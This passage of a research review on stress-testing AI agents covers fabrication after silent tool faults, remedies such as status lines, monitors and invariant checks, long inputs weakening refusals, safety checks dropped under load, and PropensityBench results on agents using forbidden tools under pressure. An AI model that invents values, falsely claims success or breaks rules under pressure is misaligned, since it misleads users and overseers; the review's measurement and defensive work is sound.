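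They call a response dishonest if it is a fabrication or a refusal with a false reason. The overall rate was 14.1%, and it depended heavily on the fault:

| Tool's reply | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Success status, value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Success status, corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Success status, out-of-date or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success status, expected field missing | 14.0% |
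| Success status, no data | 8.1% |
| Success status, text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error | 0% |
| Timeout | 0% |

Each row covers 86 questions. Even with no dishonest responses in 172 signalled faults, the true rate could be as high as about 2%, but the difference between signalled and silent faults is far too large to be chance.

The combined rate of 45.3% doesn't show how often a customer would have believed a false balance, because it counts repeating a placeholder without a warning as fabrication. "The balance is [REDACTED]" gets the same label as an invented sum. Redacted and corrupted values, the two faults that give the agent something unusable to repeat, account for 59 of the 97 dishonest responses.

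The 14.1% covers only 688 of the questions. The other 336 asked for something the tool didn't offer, so a refusal that said so was true. The model that graded the responses had marked such refusals as false, and when a person checked ten of these labels, all ten were wrong. After the researchers excluded those questions, only one response in the main test was a refusal with a false reason. There was also only one hedged answer in 5,111 responses across their experiments. In practice, the model either reported the failure or passed on a value without any caveat.

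Hedging was much more common in *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which ran 12 models on live commercial services. One service, which searches for people by job, returned an empty result with no error when a query used a department name it did not recognise. Its documentation gave only one of the at least 18 accepted names as an example. An agent looking for information security staff would try "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", and get no results each time, because the accepted term was "it".

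The agent hedged in most of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, but in 41% of them it told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. In 11 runs the agent tried a different term, but none of these attempts found the data. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform connected the agents to the services, so their interests may have partly influenced the conclusions.

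The two studies got different results for empty replies partly because they asked different questions. An existing bank account must have a balance, so a reply with no data is suspicious. But zero is a possible answer to "how many?", and the agent cannot tell from the reply whether it is a true count or the result of an unrecognised word.

### Why did clear errors still lead to fabrication?

Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 15.3% of runs where the agent was denied permission, 13.2% where a service required a login, and 14.7% where there was a timeout. By contrast, Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses after timeouts.

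Differences between models explain part of the gap. In the experiment that varied only the reply, a clear denial led to fabrication in 33% of Llama-3.1-8B's runs and none of DeepSeek-V4's. The zeros in Sethi and colleagues' table come only from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's result matches them. But the overall rate was 16.0%, so Haiku and the larger Llama must have averaged about 15%, and neither is an especially weak model.

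Kaynar and colleagues' tasks were also longer. They needed between two and seven tool calls, while Sethi and colleagues asked for one value from one tool. In these longer tasks, an agent that met a denial often already had some data from which to build an answer. Longer tasks also leave more room for ordinary mistakes, and the grading counts any wrong value stated as fact as a fabrication, even an arithmetic error unrelated to the fault. The same agents' error rate in fault-free runs would show how much this affects the results.

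Workarounds may have added to the problem. Every one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks had another route to the answer, so it made sense for an agent to keep looking. But an agent looking for a substitute can find the wrong file and present its contents as the answer. Few runs ended correctly after a permission error, so most of these searches failed. Sethi and colleagues' agents had nowhere else to look, so an honest report was the obvious choice.

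Kaynar and colleagues also added a short clause to the instructions, telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after permission errors and from 13% to 7% after login demands, so agents could have reported many of these failures honestly.

Pressure from the user can make a model more likely to falsely claim success, even when a tool has visibly failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a request and a record of such a failure. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened, such as tests passing when the program that runs them had crashed. For the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user insisted on a choice between fixed options and close to zero when the request was neutral. The requests in each group concerned different tasks, so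 the wording may not account for the whole difference.

The evidence is strongest for the effects of the model and its instructions. Task length and workarounds are plausible explanations but untested. An easy way to separate their effects from the model's would be to give Kaynar and colleagues' four agents the single-lookup questions, with the same prompt throughout.

### Ways to reduce fabrication

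Sethi and colleagues had the model write a status line before each answer, marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% (97 responses) to 0.87% (6). When prompts asked the model to verify the reply but gave it no failure status to report, 4.5% to 6.5% of responses were still dishonest. The status line also helped with prompts from existing agent frameworks, though less. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on subjects the researchers had not used to choose the remedy.

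Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the run after an error appears and can send the agent corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether the main figures appear in any tool's output and recalculates totals where it can. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. With only the program's checks on the final answer, fabrication was 13.4%. The monitor helped little with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a sum of half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

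To catch that sort of error, somebody has to query the tool again in a different way. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, describe a harness called SilentGuard that does this. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many human samples date from 2020. The harness also asks for the number of human samples not from 2020 and the number of human samples in total. The first two counts should add up to the third:

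N(human and 2020) + N(human and not 2020) = N(human).

The equation is a metamorphic relation. If the catalogue ignores the year, all three counts are the same and the equation fails.

Without protection, seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs with silent faults. When the harness ran the check and warned the agent that the result had failed, 70.1% were still wrong. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the average fell to 18.2%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. Allowing that answer without running the check left 73.3% wrong. SilentGuard withholds the failed count instead of leaving the decision to the model, and 1.7% of its answers were wrong.

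| Remedy | What the study counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status line (Sethi and colleagues) | Dishonest responses | 14.1% | 0.87% |
| Monitor and code checks (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabricated answers | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Permission to abstain, added to a warning (Dip and colleagues) | Wrong counts | 70.1% | 18.2% |

The remedies can't be ranked from these figures because the faults were so different. In Sethi and colleagues' test, a careful reader could see that the tool's reply didn't contain a current, usable value. In the catalogue test, the reply was a single believable number. A status line would probably do little there, since the model would have no reason to write "FAILED". Kaynar and colleagues' honesty clause had the same limit. It helped after visible errors, but fabrication after partial data went from 38% to 40%.

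### The cost in useful answers

An agent that refuses everything never fabricates, so a remedy for fabrication also has to be judged by whether the agent's responses are still useful. *Failure-Transparent Agents* had people grade 3,600 responses for both accuracy and usefulness. When an attachment is missing, a useful response might ask for it again or give advice that doesn't depend on its contents.

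| Instructions to the model | False claims of success | Useful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and never claim unsupported results | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The responses became more useful, not less, as the instructions tied claims more strictly to evidence. With the four fields, false claims fell from 34.0% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 25.0% to 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models in the test.

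But every task in this benchmark had a failed tool, so the results don't show whether the four fields would make an agent doubt a tool that works. The evidence for the status line has the same gap, because "FAILED" was the right status for every question and a model that always wrote it would have scored perfectly.

Dip and colleagues did include tasks without faults. The table below applies their average results for the seven open models to 1,000 requests, 250 of them with a silent fault.

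| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers due to a silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 678 | 185 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 639 | 46 |
| SilentGuard | 643 | 4 |

The warning with permission loses 39 correct answers and prevents about 140 wrong ones. Most shops would probably accept that for refunds. Under a fault, though, the user usually gets no number. The answer was "unknown" 76.8% of the time with the warning and 95.8% of the time with SilentGuard.

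GPT-5.6 lost more accuracy on fault-free tasks. Averaged over its three versions, the warning with permission lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 78.7%, which would mean about 100 fewer correct answers in the same 1,000 requests. With SilentGuard, accuracy on those tasks was 98.1%. A prompt that suits one model can therefore make another too cautious, so a tester has to measure its effect on tasks with working tools.

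SilentGuard's protection also depends on the type of fault. On six new types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. Some of these faults left the equation true, so the check could not detect them.

The monitor raised the number of correct answers overall, but it needed an average of 6.4 calls to the stronger model per run, and Haiku's correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

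Signalling a fault that would otherwise be silent can avoid much of this loss. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine public research services, which led them to use a filter name that didn't exist. When the harness rejected any filter missing from the service's published list, the agents could correct their requests, and 70.8% of answers were right. Without this check, 3.5% were. Li and colleagues got a similar result by adding the accepted department names to the tool's formal description. All 88 queries used an unrecognised name before the change, and none of 89 did afterwards.

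Such checks catch only mistakes that break a published rule. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid filter, the check on filter names rejected nothing, and every answer was wrong.

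## Experiments with long inputs, heavy traffic and deadlines

An agent can fail because it has too much to do, even when every tool works. "Load" can mean more text in one request, more requests at once, or less time and money for the task, and each kind needs its own test.

| Kind of load | What the tester varies | What stays the same | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long input | Amount of extra text in the request | The task, its correct result and the traffic | Correct results and refusals |
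| Heavy traffic | Requests per minute | The mix of tasks and their length | Delay, errors, correct results and skipped safety checks |
| Deadline or tight budget | Seconds, steps or money allowed | The task and the tools | Finished tasks, honest reports of unfinished ones and broken rules |

### Adding text to a request

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its developer advertises the largest number it accepts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models can still solve problems they solve in a short request when the request is longer but well within this limit. They split each problem into the facts and the question and put unrelated essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy out the facts and the question exactly, to check that it could still find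 them.

Llama-3.1-8B accepts inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but it can lose accuracy on much shorter ones. In one experiment, it answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, each padded to 30,000 tokens. It copied the question perfectly in 970 cases, about as often as without padding, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. On a simpler task, adding up three of 50 listed numbers, its accuracy started at 96% and fell by more than half within 7,000 tokens. A test that only involves finding a fact in a long text would not have detected either drop.

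Du and colleagues conclude that longer inputs reduce accuracy whatever the added text contains. Accuracy also dropped when they replaced the essays with blank spaces, and when they masked the filler so that the model could not use it. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that masking is a poor control. When models had to find facts in 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The drop may come from the long gap that masking leaves between the positions of the facts and the question, because models never encounter such gaps in training.

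Blank spaces are unusual input too. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of ordinary filler, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces. Among the larger models that Du and colleagues tested, 30,000 spaces lowered GPT-4o's MMLU score by one point and Claude 3.5's by 67.6 points, to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude probably gave no valid answer to many of the questions.

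The losses with essays are harder to attribute to unusual text, since essays are ordinary. But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* has no MMLU results with visible filler beyond 4,096 tokens, so it is still unclear how much harm length does by itself. A tester can avoid the question by using filler that resembles what customers send, such as old emails and order histories.

The number of jobs in a request may matter more than its length. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models succeeded less often as they were given more items to process at once. Lengthening the average item from 136 tokens to 326 with irrelevant text made little difference when the number of items stayed the same. A shop should therefore test one message containing ten refund requests separately from one long message containing a single request.

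Du and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no access to the model's internals. The model first copies out the relevant facts, then answers from a new, short prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on RULER, a test with long inputs.

### Refusals and working length

Long inputs can also change whether an agent refuses harmful requests. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks in areas such as fraud and disinformation, with harmless tasks for comparison. The experiments used the easiest versions of the tasks, which include step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task.

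| Model | Advertised limit (tokens) | Score on harmless tasks | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell gradually from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000 | Fell from about 80% to 40% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit |
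| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested | Stayed very high |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Hadeliya and colleagues report Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in their summary, but as half the original rate in their results. DeepSeek's 10-point loss was also measured at 200,000 tokens, which is more than the model accepts, so the provider may have shortened the input. AgentHarm's public test set has only 44 distinct tasks, so a measured refusal rate of 40% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 54%, which is still well above GPT-4.1-nano's original 5%.

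An agent that refuses more often isn't necessarily safer. GPT-4.1-nano got worse at harmless tasks as it refused more, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. In a few cases, an agent refused only after it had started the task, when it might already have taken harmful steps.

A drop in refusals is most dangerous while the agent can still complete tasks. Grok's refusals began to fall after 5,000 tokens, but its ability held up until about 50,000. A safety test using only short prompts would miss the danger between those lengths, as would a test at 200,000 tokens, where Grok could not complete even harmless tasks. DeepSeek's refusals dipped as padding grew to 50,000 tokens, while its scores on harmful tasks rose.

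We can call an agent's margin for input length its working length. If an agent must complete 60% of harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano no longer meets the requirement at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of its advertised limit. Grok's sharp drop came at 2.5% to 5% of its limit. DeepSeek had the smallest limit of the four but lost much less than GPT-4.1-nano or Grok. Newer models will have different working lengths, and these results suggest that advertised limits don't predict them well.

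Working length also depends on the type of padding and its position. Padding before the task, such as the history of a long conversation, did less damage than padding after it. For GPT-4.1-nano, coherent text did the least damage and descriptions of other tasks did the most.

### How traffic can change an answer

A server that runs a language model usually groups several requests into a batch, because its chips can process many requests together almost as fast as one. More traffic means larger batches. The other requests in a batch would have no effect on a customer's answer if computers did exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

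When the batch size changes, the server's software may split a long sum differently, which changes the rounding and slightly alters the model's scores for the next token. Testers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero so that it always picks the highest-scoring token. Even then, a rounding difference can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab said that nearly all language-model services give varying answers to identical requests mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size, varies.

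Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a figure of 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs. Software that does the sums in the same way for every batch size made all the outputs match, with an overhead of about 34%. (Morph sells a code-editing model, for which identical outputs are a selling point.)

Because of this variation, a tester comparing a busy period with a quiet one needs to run each task several times in each, even at temperature zero.

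Faults in the server's software can do much more damage than rounding. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes a fix to SGLang, a program for running language models, that raised the number of hidden facts a model found from 2 in 128 to all 128. Someone who saw only the first result could reasonably have concluded that the model could not read long texts.

### When safety checks go missing

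Many services use a separate program to check each customer message and each reply for harmful content. Project Iris, from Reflection AI and the SGLang team, tested these checks under load. *Where Live AI Apps Break* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026) reports that a server with standard memory clean-up missed 18.38% of the checks when 64 people used it at the same time. With protected memory, the server missed none in six hours while producing about 60 million tokens. This is strong evidence that memory handling matters, but a result at one level of traffic doesn't show how many users the standard set-up could serve before it began to miss checks.

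The effect depends on how the service treats a missing result. Suppose a checker catches 95% of harmful replies when it runs. If the service counts a missing check as a pass, and checks go missing regardless of content, it will catch only 0.95 × 0.8162, or about 78%, where 0.8162 is the share of checks completed. Customers would see nothing unusual. An attacker could weaken the protection by flooding the service with requests.

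If a safety check returns no result, the service has no evidence that the reply is safe. To fail safely, the service has to distinguish "safe", "harmful" and "no result", and hold the reply when there is no result. It can repeat the check and, if that fails too, tell the customer that the answer is delayed. It also can't display the reply word by word as the model writes it, because the customer would read it before the check finished.

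If the shop holds replies, nearly one in five would be late or blocked at the Project Iris rate, and repeated checks would add work to an already overloaded server. The shop should limit repeated checks, and it can pass held replies to its staff only while they have time to read them. It matters most that the agent waits before it acts, because an unchecked refund may be hard to reverse, while a late answer about an order is a nuisance.

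A shop can test this without heavy traffic by switching off the checker in a test environment and seeing whether a reply still gets through. AI in Testing Daily recommends confirming that an app stops safely when a check times out or returns no score.

### Deadlines in writing

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether deadlines and scarce resources make agents break rules. It gave agents tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources). Each agent had a safe tool and a forbidden tool for completing the task, and the instructions explained the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish only by breaking the rule. The right response was to keep trying the safe tool or give up.

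The agent first worked without pressure for up to 12 turns. It then got up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, each followed by up to 12 more turns. Messages about time shortened the deadline from more than six months to less than an hour. Messages about scarce resources might inform the agent that it had only one tool call left. Others concerned money, power, the agent's own survival and weak oversight. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool at any point.

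| Model | No pressure | Full sequence of messages | Full sequence, forbidden tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

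When the researchers asked them directly, the models said in more than 99% of scenarios that the forbidden tool was not allowed. The tool's name still had a large effect. One tool was called "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" in one version and "enable_direct_log_access_mode" in the other, with the same function and warning in both.

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% is not all due to pressure, because the full sequence gives an agent 13 rounds in which to break the rule and the baseline gives it one. Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule in 3.6% of scenarios in a single round. At that rate per round, it could break the rule in as much as 38% of scenarios over 13 rounds, so the extra opportunities alone could explain its 12.2% over the full sequence. They can't explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's result, because at a constant 3.7% per round it would have broken the rule in at most 39% of scenarios, about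 half the actual figure.

Gemini 2.0 Flash must therefore have become more likely to break the rule as the test went on, perhaps because of the messages or the growing record of failed attempts. Many violations came right after a message, including more than 90% of GPT-4o's, and agents often cited the pressure as their reason. But each message also started a new round, so a plain "please continue" might have had some of the same effect. A control group that got neutral messages and the same errors would separate the effect of the pressure from that of the failed attempts.

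Sehwag and colleagues also report the average pressure level at which each model broke the rule. This average doesn't measure how much pressure a model can take, because it leaves out the scenarios in which the model never broke the rule. It was 5.8 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for o3, although o3 broke the rule far less often.

### Deadlines in practice

One objection to *PropensityBench* is that its pressure exists only in writing. No clock was running, and an agent told it had one call left could make more. A model that recognised the scenario as fiction might behave differently in a real company.

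The objection is weaker for language models than it would be for people. Real deadlines usually reach a model as text too, such as a message from a manager, so the experiment shows how agents respond to such messages, but not what happens when time runs out. If an agent ignores the warning, the harness may stop it halfway through a refund, after it has marked the order as returned but before it has sent the money.

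A tester can separate these effects by running the same tasks in four conditions:

| | The agent gets a message about the deadline | The agent gets no message |
|---|---|---|
| The harness enforces the deadline | Ordinary use with a known time limit | The cut-off comes as a surprise |
| The harness does not enforce it | Written pressure only, as in *PropensityBench* | Baseline |

The bottom row shows the effect of the message alone, and the right-hand column that of the cut-off alone. If the message helps the agent finish important steps first, the agent should do better in the top-left condition than in the top-right. The tester can then find the margin by shortening the limit from ten minutes to five, two and one, and can tighten a cap on tool calls or spending in the same way.

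### Raising traffic in steps, then lowering it

A traffic test should raise traffic and then lower it, because a service may stay slow after a rush ends. The tester starts at ordinary traffic, doubles it at each step until the service fails a requirement, and then returns through the same steps. Each step has the same mix of tasks and lasts long enough for delays to settle, perhaps 15 minutes.

The tester should start new conversations at a fixed rate, because real customers keep arriving even when the service is slow. If the test instead uses 64 simulated customers who each wait for a reply before writing again, traffic falls as the service slows. When replies take 10 seconds, they send 64/10, or 6.4, messages per second. When replies take 20 seconds, they send only 3.2.

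Here are invented results for the refund agent:

| Step | New conversations per minute | Delay that 95% of replies stay under | Conversations ending in an error | Refunds correct | Safety checks missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 s | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 s | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| 3 | 40 | 9 s | 1% | 96% | 4% |
| 4 | 80 | 35 s | 12% | 84% | 18% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 s | 8% | 88% | 11% |
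| 6 | 20 | 5 s | 0% | 97% | 0% |

Suppose the shop requires delays under 10 seconds, 95% correct refunds and no missing checks. At 40 conversations per minute, the agent meets the first two requirements but misses 4% of its checks. Its margin is therefore between 20 and 40 conversations per minute, and a shop that monitored only speed and errors would overestimate it.

At the peak, 84% of conversations end in a correct refund and 12% end in an error. Of the 88% that finish without an error, about 95% (84/88) end in a correct refund. Most of the loss therefore comes from errors, and the quality of completed work hardly changes. If correct refunds had fallen to 84% with no errors, the problem would be much harder for customers to notice.

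Steps 3 and 5 have the same traffic, but the service does much worse in step 5. Old requests may still be waiting, or agents may be retrying calls that failed at the peak. Recovery time is the time from the end of the peak until every measure returns to its normal range and stays there. To measure it, the tester needs records for each minute, because the average for a whole step doesn't show when the service recovered.

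The spread of delays is useful as well. Rabanser and colleagues measure how much an agent's time, cost and other resources vary between runs of the same task. They divide the standard deviation of each by its mean, average the results, and calculate

resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean).

If only time is measured, and the times have a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the score is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Tripling every delay would leave the score unchanged, so the score can't replace a measurement of the delay itself.

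Long messages take the server more work to process, so the shop should repeat the test with a realistic share of them. A service that handles 40 short conversations per minute may fail with 40 long ones.

### An overloaded service or a changed model?

An outside tester may find that an agent's answers are slower and worse on Monday morning than on Sunday night, but several causes can produce the same outputs. The server may be short of memory and dropping stored data, it may have a software fault like the one in SGLang, or the provider may have rerouted requests or updated the model without notice.

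If repeated tests show scores recovering every night and falling every morning, load is a more likely cause than a permanent change of model. But a provider that switches to a smaller model whenever traffic is high would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't rule out a temporary change of model.

A tester can't easily measure the effects of heavy traffic by creating it. On a large provider's service, a few hundred extra requests may make no measurable difference, and the tester's account will probably reach its rate limit before it can send enough to have an effect. Flooding somebody else's service without permission is also an attack.

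A tester could use the provider's records to find out why a service gave worse answers at a certain time. For each request, the records would need to show which model version ran, how large the batch was, how long the request waited and whether every safety check returned a result. Without them, the tester can report when the answers got worse, but not why.

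## Estimating failures too rare to see in ordinary tests

Suppose the refund agent handles 3,000 test requests without a mistake. If each request goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance of 3,000 successes is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For n tests without a mistake, the bound is about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

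A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 wrong refunds in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and one in a billion takes about three billion. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests. The same arithmetic determines how far driverless cars must drive to show that their rate of fatal crashes is low.

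The bound applies to future customers only if the 3,000 requests are a random sample of real ones, not 40 requests repeated 75 times each.

### The limit in safety-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical equipment on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

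Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a black-box test of life-critical software would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

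They allow an exception for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. If a system takes one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. A refund agent is closer to the slow kind because a shop can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. The main limit is then cost. At one cent per conversation, three million tests would cost $30,000 and three billion would cost $30 million.

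In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. With longer tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test harness works and whether the judge marks outputs correctly. For language models, the judge is often another language model. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with a person on 200 responses. The two agreed on 80% of them, and the judge caught 76% of the failures that the person found. If a judge with that detection rate finds no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.13%, compared with 0.1% for a judge that catches every failure.

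False alarms can distort the estimate far more than missed failures. If a failure happens once in 10,000 responses, a judge that wrongly fails one good response in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure. People can recheck the flagged responses to remove false alarms, but they can't recheck millions of passed responses to find missed failures.

### Shortcuts to a lower bound

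Littlewood and Strigini show how much other evidence would have to contribute to make up for missing tests. An engineer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To claim a 50% chance of a million hours without failure after so short a test, the engineer must have believed roughly that before the test began.

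Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is to add a second system and multiply the two failure rates, which is valid only if the systems fail independently. In that case, a refund agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 requests and a checker that misses one mistake in 1,000 should together let through one wrong refund in a million requests. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence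 would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. A confusing refund request could likewise mislead both the agent and its checker, especially if they use the same model. Measuring how often both fail together takes about as many tests as measuring a single system with that failure rate.

A wide safety margin doesn't prove that a system rarely fails. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load, because its behaviour changes smoothly with weight. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity and fails on particular combinations of events, so stress testing can at best help find bugs, not measure dependability. Their argument applies to AI agents too. An agent's performance may appear to decline smoothly as stress increases, but that curve is an average over many tasks.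 An agent that tolerates timeouts on 20% of its calls may still pay the wrong customer once in 100,000 ordinary requests.

### Searching for the worst case

A tester can search for a rare failure instead of waiting for one, for example by having a program rewrite a request thousands of times and keep whichever version brings the agent closest to a mistake. A successful search proves that the failure can happen but, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, it doesn't establish how often. The search selects inputs that are likely to cause trouble, so the agent's failure rate during the search doesn't measure its failure rate on customers' requests.

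Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, explain that a search for failures can overstate risk by finding ones too rare ever to come up in practice, or understate it by missing common ones if it uses the wrong kind of input or gets stuck.

Some searches favour likely failures over bizarre ones. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. The search runs a flight simulator and controls its random events, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. It gives each simulated flight a higher score the closer the aircraft come to each other, then adds the logarithm of each random event's probability, so unlikely events lower the score. By trial and error, the search learns to produce near-collisions from events that are as likely as possible.

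Suppose one near-collision needs a one-in-1,000 manoeuvre and a one-in-10 delay. Its probability is one in 10,000, and the logarithms add up to −9.2. Another needs ten separate one-in-10 events, so its probability is one in ten billion and the sum is −23. The search ranks the first higher, and it is also the more useful one for an engineer to fix. But there could be a million different sequences like the second, with the same total probability as the first. The probability of the most likely failure therefore doesn't give the overall failure rate.

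### Requests that fail only sometimes

A language model's outputs vary, so it can also fail only rarely when given the same request repeatedly. Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen 2.5 7B 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test, five times each. The model gave no unsafe response to 4,923 of them. In a separate run of 150 attempts per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 produced at least one unsafe response. The overall share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the short run and 7.54% in the long one. Five attempts per prompt were therefore enough to measure the average, but they missed many risky prompts. For any one prompt, five safe responses only put an upper bound of about 45% on the failure rate.

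A tester can predict better than chance which prompts will produce the hidden failures. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the short run to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B. The ranking makes failures easier to find, but the top tenth alone is not a representative sample for estimating the overall failure rate.

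An input's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a given behaviour, and it is often small but not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get round its safety training. When the model always picked its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it picked tokens at random in the usual way, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. For one request, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to about one in 700.

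### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

Jones and colleagues forecast failures in a much larger set of requests than the one they test. They measure each test request's elicitation probability (the chance that it produces the failure), then extrapolate how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

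ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p. It is −1.93 for 0.1%, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests whose score is above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Let Q be the score that only one request in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Then

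−log n = aQ + b, which gives Q = −(log n + b)/a.

(In the paper, this last equation has the sign of b reversed.) Converting Q back into a probability gives p = exp(−exp(−Q)), so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor.

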